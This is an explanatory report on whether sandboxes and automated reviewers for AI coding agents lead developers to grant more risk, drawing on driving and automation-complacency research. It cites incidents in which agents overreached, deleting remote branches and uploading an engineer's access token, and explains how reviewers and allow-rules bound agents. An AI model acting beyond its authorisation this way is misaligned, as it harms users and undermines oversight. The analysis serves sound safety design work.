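# Background safety tools for AI agents and whether they make people less careful

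## What a background safety tool is and how it could change behaviour

An AI agent is a program in which a language model writes text and also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, opening web pages and sending data to other systems. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a software developer's own machine, often with the developer's passwords and access rights. A background safety tool checks or limits those actions without asking the developer each time. Researchers in road safety and aviation have long asked whether protection makes people less careful. Background safety tools raise the same question, because they might lead people to give agents more freedom, and that freedom could do more harm than the tools prevent.

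Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test and then to "clean up old branches", the leftover side versions of the code that pile up in most projects. The agent issues forty commands over half an hour, and a second model, the automated reviewer, checks each one before it runs. The reviewer allows the first thirty-nine without the developer seeing the checks. It blocks the fortieth, which would delete a batch of branches on the team's shared server, because the deletion is hard to undo and the vague request may have meant only the branches on the developer's own machine. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, deletes the local branches instead, and finishes the job.

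The blocked command is modelled on a real incident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Such actions are called overreach because they go beyond what the user asked for or authorised, usually because the agent is trying to help. Blocks may be rarer in practice than one in forty. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that required no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. In four of those seven, the agent carried on by a safer path, and in three it stopped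 and asked the user.

### Who decides whether an action runs

Under manual approval, the agent shows a permission prompt before each consequential action, asking the user to allow or deny it. In Claude Code, these prompts cover most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

Few people want to answer every prompt, so the tools also accept allow-rules, standing settings that let a type of action run without a prompt. These can be as narrow as a rule for the command that runs a project's tests, or much broader. A rule for every command that begins with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in that language, which comes close to permission for everything. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in Codex, warns that broad rules often remove the boundary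 the reviewer is meant to guard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly notes that "always allow" choices spare the user prompts but silently widen what the agent may access.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It applies whatever the agent attempts and does not judge individual actions. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands there, without network access. It must ask before going beyond these limits. Sandboxes need upkeep because, as Anthropic's engineers note, each new capability has to be configured, and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

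An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of the user. In Claude Code, this setting is called auto mode. The program first applies the user's own rules, then allows most reading and most editing inside the project without review, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. In the design Anthropic's engineers described, a quick filter that leans towards blocking checks each action, and a slower step with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. In Codex, the reviewer acts only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the file and network limits do not change.

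In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission checks. Claude Code's version still stops before a few actions, such as running a command that would delete the user's home directory. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode that also removes the limits on file and network access.

In this report, sandboxes and automated reviewers are background safety tools, and a developer can run both at once. Manual approval is not one, because it works by interrupting the developer.

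### Four changes that can look alike

Suppose the developer in the session behaves differently a month later. "Less careful" could describe several things, with different causes and different remedies.

The developer might connect the agent to a live customer database that was previously off limits, because the reviewer makes this feel safe. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The idea comes largely from research on driving. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes it as road users' tendency to adapt their behaviour to changes they perceive as improving safety. In James Hedlund's version of the hypothesis, given in a 2000 lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. They may use up only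 part of it, as when a driver with better brakes goes a little faster but is still safer than before. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a paper on the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the further hypothesis that people act to restore a preferred level of perceived risk.

The developer might also stop looking at the record of what the agent did. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, so this would count as complacency only if the agent and its reviewer were too unreliable to justify it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It is hard to measure. Some researchers infer it only after an operator has missed a failure, which *Automation-Induced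 Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes as somewhat circular because the outcome then defines the cause. Researchers can instead compare how often a person checks with how often they should. By that standard, not watching a very reliable machine can be the right choice.

Habituation is a decline in attention to a signal that is repeated often, and it does not depend on any belief about safety. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence of it in both brain responses and behaviour as people see computer warnings repeatedly. With permission prompts, habituation leads to approval fatigue, where users approve requests without reading them because there are so many. Background safety tools do not cause approval fatigue, and vendors offer them partly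 to reduce it.

The last possibility is that the developer grants more because the tool does protect them. This is reasonable delegation, though from outside it can look exactly like risk compensation. Even the economists who studied drivers did not treat offsetting behaviour as a blunder. Vrolix, following work by Crandall and Graham from 1984, calls it a substitution, in which people respond to a less harmful risk by taking more of it for the benefits it brings. Whether the developer's estimate of the protection is roughly right seems to separate delegation from risk compensation better than motive does. A developer who knows what the reviewer misses, keeps backups and lets the agent work overnight on a project that is easy to restore is delegating, whereas another may let the agent work overnight only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

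Approval logs are not enough to tell which of these has happened. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that sets future permissions from past approvals could therefore allow actions that people approved only because they were tired.

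### How a safeguard that nobody notices could matter

Risk compensation and delegation both depend on what people believe about their protection, so someone who does not know that a safeguard exists cannot respond to it. Vrolix reports a rule of thumb from Hedlund, one of four conditions he set out, that road users are unlikely to compensate for a measure they do not easily notice. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, reported a possible exception in people who wore a helmet that the experimenters presented only as a mount for an eye tracker.

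A tool that users don't know exists should not make them less careful, but coding agents mostly have tools that users know about and don't see working. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, keeps the name of the mode in the status bar and displays a notification when the classifier blocks an action. The user therefore knows about the classifier, much as a driver knows about an airbag, but does not see the actions it approves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) calls for more disclosure than this, saying that any such system should be transparent about when and how it uses a language model to make permission decisions.

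A tool like this could change behaviour in at least four ways, most directly through publicity. When Anthropic made the reviewer a default, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) told customers that it had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's testing. It also said that the tool does not eliminate risk and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Even an accurate announcement can leave people with a wrong idea of what a safeguard covers. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises this worry about search engines that could detect illness from people's queries. If the companies disclosed such screening, some users might assume that it would alert them and put off seeing a doctor. But only around 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, and the screening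 could not help people who never did. Codex's reviewer has a similar gap because it evaluates only the agent's requests to cross a boundary, so users who think it checks everything will overestimate its protection.

A safety tool's success can mislead users even without publicity. A user who sees a thousand uneventful actions may conclude that the agent rarely attempts anything dangerous, when the record depends on both the agent and the reviewer. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted attempted violations separately from violations that took effect. In one set of tests, Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%, so anyone judging by outcomes alone would have missed half of the attempted violations. The mistake matters when the user runs the agent without the reviewer, such as in bypass mode or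 another product. Vrolix describes a model by the psychologist Klebelsberg that fits this case, in which safety declines when subjective safety, the safety people feel, rises proportionally more than objective safety. Notifications of blocked actions should weaken this false sense of safety, but they may not, because a block can either remind a user that the agent attempts dangerous things or reassure the user that the reviewer will catch them.

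A permission prompt stops an action and reminds the user that the agent is about to do something with consequences, so removing prompts takes away information as well as interruptions. In the OpenAI snapshot, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with three times under the automated reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which gives the user fewer occasions to think about the task. How much information is lost depends on how much users were still getting from the prompts. Most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks as the least informative form of approval request. If users had already stopped reading them, most of the reminder was lost before the automated reviewer was introduced.

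The remaining route doesn't require any change in the user's beliefs. Vendors and administrators know about the safeguard, and they set the defaults for everyone else. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employee there may never have thought about permissions and still work with an agent that asks for permission far less often. This seems to me the real answer to the puzzle, because the people who respond to the safeguard are different from the people who bear the result.

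Knowing about the reviewer can also lead an organisation to tighten limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a central configuration that turns on the automated reviewer and requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox, which rules out full access. Whether a new default loosens limits depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that the classifier is a substantial improvement for someone in bypass mode but arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

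### The break-even arithmetic

More freedom for the agent is part of what these products are for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the first announcement of the feature, presented it as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions, and Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer increases OpenAI's confidence in long tasks without live human oversight. That people will use agents more is therefore no objection by itself. What matters is how much more they can do before the benefit disappears, and a short formula gives the answer:

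Expected harm = exposure × (1 − catch rate) × average loss

Exposure is the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts over some period. It grows as people use the agent more or give it more permissions. The catch rate is the share of those actions that a human or automated reviewer blocks, and the miss rate is the share that gets through. Average loss is the average damage from a dangerous action that isn't blocked.

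Now let the catch rate rise from c0 to c1. Harm still falls as long as exposure times average loss grows by a factor smaller than

(1 − c0) / (1 − c1)

The break-even exposure is the old miss rate divided by the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year, a tired user catches 20% of them, and each miss costs $1,000. The user misses 80, which costs $80,000. An automated reviewer that catches 80% misses 20, which costs $20,000. The break-even exposure is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the agent would have to attempt 400 dangerous actions a year, or 200 at twice the average loss, to bring the harm back to $80,000.

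The tool still helps when people compensate for it, as long as their exposure rises less than fourfold. If exposure doubles, harm is $40,000, which is half the old figure but twice what an engineer would predict from the catch rate alone. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans draws the same distinction on his site Science Serving Society, where he defines the engineering effect of a measure as the change to expect if users behave exactly as before.

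A developer who overestimates the reviewer can misjudge how much extra exposure is safe. If the developer thinks it catches 98% of dangerous actions when it really catches 80%, the break-even factor appears to be 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, and a tenfold increase in exposure looks comfortably safe. In fact, that increase multiplies the harm by 2.5, to $200,000.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the catch rate stays fixed as exposure grows. Wider permissions bring new kinds of action, and a reviewer that does well on ordinary coding commands may do worse on a payroll system. An average loss can also hide a rare disaster that would outweigh years of small savings. The formula also leaves out the work the agent gets done. If exposure quadruples because the developer completes four times as many similar tasks, total harm returns to its original level, but harm per task falls to a quarter. A company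 might accept the same total harm in exchange for more work, but a customer whose data the agent handles gets no share of the extra output and has more reason to care about the total.

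## 1975 to 2000: the claim that drivers offset safety measures

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts for every occupant, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash and windshields that resist penetration. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which cancelled the benefit. Similar claims predate the rules. Leonard Evans's book chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) opens with a remark from 1938 that a driver with better brakes soon learns how quickly the car can stop and leaves only the same relative margin as before. In 1949 the statistician Reuben Smeed accepted that there would nearly always be some tendency of this kind, but saw no reason why it should lead to exactly as many accidents as before.

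### Peltzman's driver

Peltzman treated safety as something drivers can exchange for other things they want. Speed saves time but raises the chance of a crash, so a driver goes faster until the next minute saved is no longer worth the added danger. Seat belts and padded dashboards reduce the harm from a crash, so each extra mile per hour adds less expected injury, and a speed that was once too dangerous becomes worth the risk. Peltzman called what drivers get in exchange for the added safety "driving intensity".

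People outside the car get no protection from its seat belts. If Peltzman was right, deaths inside cars should fall by less than engineers expect, and deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists should rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 people a year die inside cars and 10,000 die as pedestrians, and that new standards cut an occupant's chance of dying in a given crash by 20%. If nobody drives differently, the standards save 8,000 lives. If crashes of every kind rise by 10%, occupant deaths fall to 35,200 but pedestrian deaths rise to 11,000, so the standards save only 3,800 lives. If crashes rise by about 19%, total deaths return to about 50,000, with 38,100 inside cars and 11,900 outside.

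Peltzman reported something close to that last case. He analysed trends in published US death figures alongside economic and other variables. His most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Deaths of occupants had fallen, while deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen. He was more cautious about the cause. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a version for the American Enterprise Institute, he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

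The economic argument holds even if drivers offset only part of a safety measure's benefit. The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, makes this point on Econlib. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but their total spending on it may still fall. Henderson also gives a family example of the reverse effect, in which less protection led to more careful driving. When his daughter, then about seven, unbuckled her belt to reach a book in the back of the car, he slowed from at least 65 mph to 55 and watched the road more closely.

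Only data could show whether the offset was complete, and the data were weak. Peltzman had to estimate how many Americans would have died without the standards, which was hard because many other things affect traffic deaths. Evans cites a rule of thumb that the yearly percentage change in US traffic deaths is about two thirds of the percentage change in industrial production. By that rule, a year of 6% industrial growth adds about 4% to deaths, enough to hide the effect of a measure that cuts deaths by 4%. The rise in motorcyclist deaths could instead have come from more people riding motorcycles.

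Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, went back to the original data and reported numerous errors. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, wrote that many researchers still thought the standards had failed to save lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data, found little or no evidence of offsetting behaviour, and concluded that the legislation had been important in reducing deaths.

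Other researchers found that cars that met the belt rules had 40% fewer occupant deaths than cars that did not. They were also much less likely to strike other people, whereas Peltzman's argument implies they would do so more often, although people who buy newer cars may also drive differently. Evans adds that most of the standards were nearly invisible to drivers, who could hardly have responded to changes they did not know about, such as a stronger steering column. This evidence contradicts Peltzman's claim that drivers completely offset the standards, but they may partly offset the features they notice.

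### Wilde's thermostat

In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a stronger claim. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people keep returning to a target level of risk, which they accept in exchange for the benefits of an activity. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a heated room for a while, but only turning the dial changes the average temperature. In Wilde's theory, the accident rate provides the feedback, and people become more careful when it rises and less careful when it falls.

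In Peltzman's theory, drivers might offset any share of a safety gain by driving faster, depending on how much they value time. In Wilde's, they eventually offset all of it, unless the measure also changes how much risk they want. The encyclopaedia gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers whose desire for health has not changed would smoke twice as many.

To refute the theory, researchers would have to show that a measure reduced accidents per hour of driving or per head of population, and that the reduction lasted after drivers had had time to notice the measure. A fall in deaths per kilometre would not be enough, because people might use the added safety to travel further. Researchers would also have to show that the target had not changed, but the theory gives no way to measure it. *Risk Compensation*, a set of teaching slides by Masliah (2018), summarises Rune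 Elvik's 2004 objection that supporters can say the target changed whenever accidents fall and stayed the same whenever they do not.

Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor found support for Wilde in *Risk homeostasis theory*, but even they conceded that his theory allows compensation to be too small, exact or too large in the short term, so any short-term result could fit. They put 70 people in a driving simulator for two short drives. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 mph in one drive and 30 to 40 mph in the other, and the faster traffic left less time to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. Participants made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer vehicles in the more dangerous drive, so they more than made up for the added danger. But they also drove faster and followed more closely, and a driver behind a faster car has less reason to overtake.

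Long-term figures are harder to reconcile with a fixed target. Evans reported that US deaths per unit of distance were more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and argued that no reasonable conversion to deaths per hour could close the gap. Wilde preferred deaths per head of population, which he said showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987. His critics replied that this rate fell by 26% between 1966, about when federal regulation began, and 1987.

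Wilde's supporters could also point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend once drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive, but they could do that without aiming for a fixed level of risk. When a journal reopened the debate over Wilde's theory, Evans compared the decision to publishing a special issue on whether the earth is flat.

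### Evans's feedback factor

Evans wanted a way to record how much of an expected benefit people actually received, without assuming a reason for their behaviour. He wrote:

Actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is the engineering effect, which assumes that behaviour stays the same, and f is the feedback factor. When f is 0, behaviour has not altered the result. When f is −1, changes in behaviour have cancelled the whole benefit.

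| Feedback factor | Result | An example from Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | More benefit than expected | After the US imposed a 55 mph limit in 1974, crashes may also have declined on roads where the limit had not changed |
| About 0 | The expected benefit | Laws that require seat belts, with f between −0.1 and 0.2 |
| Between −1 and 0 | Part of the benefit | Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster but kept a larger margin against skidding |
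| −1 | No benefit | Many studies of driver education found no sign of a safety effect |
| Below −1 | Net harm | Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones |

An experiment by Evans and Robert Herman can be used to calculate a value of f. Drivers waited at a junction on a private road and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. The experimenters could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. With full acceleration, the car cleared the junction 0.50 seconds sooner, but drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They kept 0.13 of the 0.50 seconds, or 26%, as extra safety margin, so f = 0.26 − 1 = −0.74. If drivers responded to better brakes in the same proportion, an expected 10% cut in crashes would shrink to 2.6%. The calculation is only illustrative, because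 crash risk may not change in proportion to seconds of margin, and Evans thought most of the evidence too uncertain to support exact values.

In the earlier invented example of an automated reviewer, harm fell by 50% instead of 75% because exposure doubled, so f was about −0.33.

Evans found in the traffic evidence that drivers tend to offset part of the benefit of measures that improve how a car performs, such as better brakes and tyres. He saw little response to measures that only make a crash less harmful, such as seat belts. However, the ILO Encyclopaedia cites a 1994 study in which habitual non-wearers drove faster and followed other cars more closely when they had to wear belts.

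Like the brakes, an automated reviewer both prevents harm and lets the agent work with fewer stops. Evans thought that fastening a seat belt might encourage care by reminding the driver that crashes happen, whereas an automated reviewer removes reminders of risk.

### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops in a shorter distance. Klaus Langwieder predicted in 1986, based on German crash records, that fitting ABS to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. German insurers found higher crash rates among cars with ABS, but comparing cars with and without it was not a fair test of the prediction, because riskier drivers might be more likely to buy the system.

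Researchers in Munich avoided the problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a report on the trial, describes it as a test of Wilde's theory, under which ABS should not lastingly reduce accidents. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Drivers with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

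The ILO Encyclopaedia, which sets out Wilde's case, cites the trial as support because the ABS cabs had no fewer accidents and their drivers were more careless. Evans sees the same trial as evidence of a partial benefit, because the crashes that ABS seemed to cause, for example through less caution on snow and ice, were less severe than those it prevented. The value of f was about −1 for the number of crashes but between −1 and 0 for the harm they did.

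Evans's interpretation seems better, though neither is well established. Langwieder's forecast was about severe crashes, so an unchanged total number of crashes does not contradict it. Crash counts also vary by chance, and even a comparison with 700 crashes in each group would miss a true 10% reduction about half the time. The behavioural data came later than the accident data, so they cannot show that inattention caused the crashes that were counted.

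A Finnish study found a similar result with reflector posts, a much simpler device. Researchers randomly chose 548 km of highway to receive the posts and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and accidents per kilometre driven did not fall.

Other motorists may respond less to antilock brakes (ABS) than taxi drivers do, because taxi drivers spend all day learning what their brakes can do. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, found no significant difference in speed between cars with and without ABS on Ohio roads. They also mention a national survey in which many drivers did not know whether their own car had ABS.

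### Hedlund's four conditions

By the late 1990s, researchers had examples of large responses to safety measures, small ones and none, but little agreement on why they differed. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) noted how little anyone knew about which characteristics of a safety measure lead people to adapt. In a review published in 2000, Hedlund thought the evidence overwhelming that compensation does not cancel every safety measure, but he also warned readers to "never assume that behaviour will not change". He argued that compensation is unlikely unless four conditions hold: people notice the measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and they are free to change it.

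An office worker whose company runs an agent inside a sandbox may not know about it, so the first condition predicts little compensation. Evans knew of no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change they couldn't see. A run of uneventful tasks could still make the worker bolder, as Wilde's feedback loop would predict, and an agent can finish dozens in a week.

The first condition gives no such reassurance about a developer who has switched on an automated reviewer and knows what it is for. It gives even less about an administrator who chooses a reviewer for its catch rate and then sets other people's permissions. The administrator is most like a highway authority that installs crash barriers and then raises the speed limit, which will lead even drivers who never noticed the barriers to go faster.

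Whether a safety measure changes someone's behavior depends on what they experience while using it. Drivers notice improved brakes whenever they slow down, but not a reinforcing beam inside the door. An automated reviewer is more like the brakes, because the developer no longer has to stop and answer prompts. A tool that only records an agent's actions for later inspection doesn't change the developer's working day, so it gives them less reason to behave differently.

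A developer also has a reason to change, since wider permissions let the agent work longer without help. Evans doubted that motorists care as much about saving time as economists suppose, because he had watched people wait for slow elevators and then walk slowly to their cars. He allowed that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can put a price on the time, and software companies are in much the same position. Giving agents more freedom may get more work done, but a security administrator who has to answer for a breach may gain little from the extra output.

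Hedlund illustrated the last condition with sport. Some ice hockey and American football players used their protective equipment to play more violently within the rules, and in some cases the sport tightened the rules in response. A developer working alone can add a broad allow-rule or switch to bypass mode at any time. An employee whose company enforces a central configuration may want to do the same but be unable to, so compensation there depends mostly on the administrator.

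An informed developer who works alone therefore meets all four conditions, and so does an administrator with a reason to loosen the limits. But Hedlund's rules can only be used to judge when compensation is unlikely, not to predict how large it will be when nothing prevents it. Drivers know when they are wearing a seat belt, many would like to arrive sooner, and they can speed up whenever they choose, yet Evans estimated the feedback factor for belt laws at close to zero.

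## 1983 to 2026: how people watch automation that rarely fails

A driver with better brakes is still driving, but when a machine takes over the task itself, the person's main job becomes watching the machine, and being less careful means watching it less. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that people do this job badly however hard they try. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

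Designers often see the human operator as the unreliable part of a plant, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

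Taking over is hard too, because skills fade without practice. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that, and the process is probably behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never learn it. By this argument, the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

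A developer who manually approves an agent's commands is also watching for rare problems, since the agent issues commands quickly and nearly all of them are harmless. Bainbridge recommended artificial help for rare events, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". An automated reviewer provides such help, but the developer still has to notice when the reviewer is wrong.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how badly people monitor automation, which Bainbridge had not done. Their paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reports two experiments with 40 participants. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first experiment, with 24 adults.

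Each participant sat at a simulated cockpit display with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task, watching four gauges for faults, was automated. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted away from the middle. Usually the automation detected the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

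For half the participants, the automation caught faults at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers expected people to form a fixed opinion of automation whose reliability never changed and then to stop questioning it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives average detection rates of 82% when the automation's reliability varied and 33% when it stayed constant. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. Participants whose automation was constantly poor did no better than those whose automation was constantly good, so detection depended on whether reliability changed. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than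 the variable group.

In the experiment where participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whichever kind of automation they had. Boredom alone therefore cannot explain the result. People missed failures when they had other tasks to do, as developers usually do while an agent is working.

By a rough calculation, people and the variable automation together caught more faults than people and the better constant automation, even though the variable automation caught fewer on its own. The better constant automation caught 87.5% of faults, and if the people watching it caught 33% of the rest, the total was about 92%. The variable automation caught only about 72% on average, but the people watching it caught 82% of the rest, for a total of about 95%. Parasuraman and colleagues also measured better combined performance with variable automation.

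Even the better automation failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than a system people would call reliable. The researchers suspected complacency would still be a problem at 99% reliability or above, but they did not test this. People might watch a machine even less closely if it nearly always works, but they would also have far fewer failures to miss.

### Following the machine's advice

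Some automation also recommends what to do. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this kind of aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information. Students performed simulated flight tasks with or without a highly reliable but imperfect aid, and all of them could see gauges that were always correct.

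Participants with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not flag. They responded correctly to about 59% of these events, compared with about 97% for participants who watched the gauges without an aid. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong advice in roughly two thirds of the cases where the gauges contradicted it. An automated reviewer that blocks dangerous actions mostly encourages errors of omission, because a developer who sees no block may take that as evidence that an action is safe.

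*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems, with attention central to both. It reports that both affect experts as well as beginners. It also reports that simple practice does not cure complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that working in a team does not remove that bias.

That last conclusion may be too pessimistic if "prevent" means "reduce". In a 2000 study of crews, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. In another experiment that year, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making people answerable for mistakes seems to help more than telling them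 to be careful, although the students in this laboratory experiment had little else at stake.

### When looking away is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 for the stricter test of complacency, which compares how often people look at a display with how often they should. A person with three tasks cannot look at all of them at once, so they will miss something even if they divide their attention as well as possible. Investigators who count only missed failures may blame operators, but "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

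The objection applies to the 1993 result. In the version Parasuraman and colleagues described in 1992, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but still required them to supervise the automation. Participants who rarely looked at the gauges were partly doing as they were told. Parasuraman and colleagues did not report how many gauge faults were worth a given loss of joystick accuracy, so nobody can calculate how often participants should have looked.

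Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the constant and variable groups on the joystick or fuel tasks. The variable group caught far more faults without measurably neglecting those tasks, so the constant group could apparently have done the same. With 24 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small drop in performance on them.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the matter by calculating the best monitoring strategy. Their paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this type. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could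 have, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made it less efficient. These people may have been slow to learn a good strategy rather than complacent.

In other settings, reliability changes the optimum a great deal. Suppose an agent runs on its own, and any error it makes keeps doing damage until somebody notices. A check costs c, errors begin at an average rate of r per hour, and an unnoticed error costs D per hour. If the developer checks every T hours, an error lasts T/2 hours on average, and the hourly cost is

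c/T + rDT/2

The first part falls and the second rises as checks become rarer. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/rD). The costs below use invented values of $1 for c and $100 for D.

| Average time between errors | Time between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Cost of errors per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1 hour (best) | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 50 hours | 10 hours | $0.10 | $10.00 | $10.10 |
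| 5,000 hours | 1 hour | $1.00 | $0.01 | $1.01 |
| 5,000 hours | 10 hours (best) | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 5,000 hours | 40 hours | $0.03 | $0.40 | $0.43 |

If the agent becomes a hundred times more reliable, the developer should check it a tenth as often. An error will then go unnoticed for five hours on average. This isn't complacent, though an investigator who looked only at the delay might call it that. A developer who kept checking every hour would lose about five times as much as necessary to checks and unnoticed errors combined. Checking every 40 hours would be complacent, but the developer would still lose less than by checking every hour. The developer would lose far more by overestimating the agent's reliability a hundredfold and checking every ten hours when errors really occur every 50.

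The formula assumes that a later check can limit the damage. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, only a check beforehand helps, and its value depends on how good the checker is. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a tired developer would notice 20% of the dangerous ones, and each one that runs causes a $1,000 loss. Reading a command then saves 20 cents on average. If reading takes 15 seconds and the developer's time costs $60 an hour, it costs 25 cents, so approving without reading is cheaper. If the loss were $10,000, reading would save $2 on average, far more than it costs.

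A developer's best choice may still be bad for someone else. If the developer bears only a hundredth of the damage and customers bear the rest, then under the formula the developer's best rate of checking is a tenth of the rate that would be best for everyone together. Applying Moray and Inagaki's standard therefore requires deciding whose losses count.

### Handing the task back
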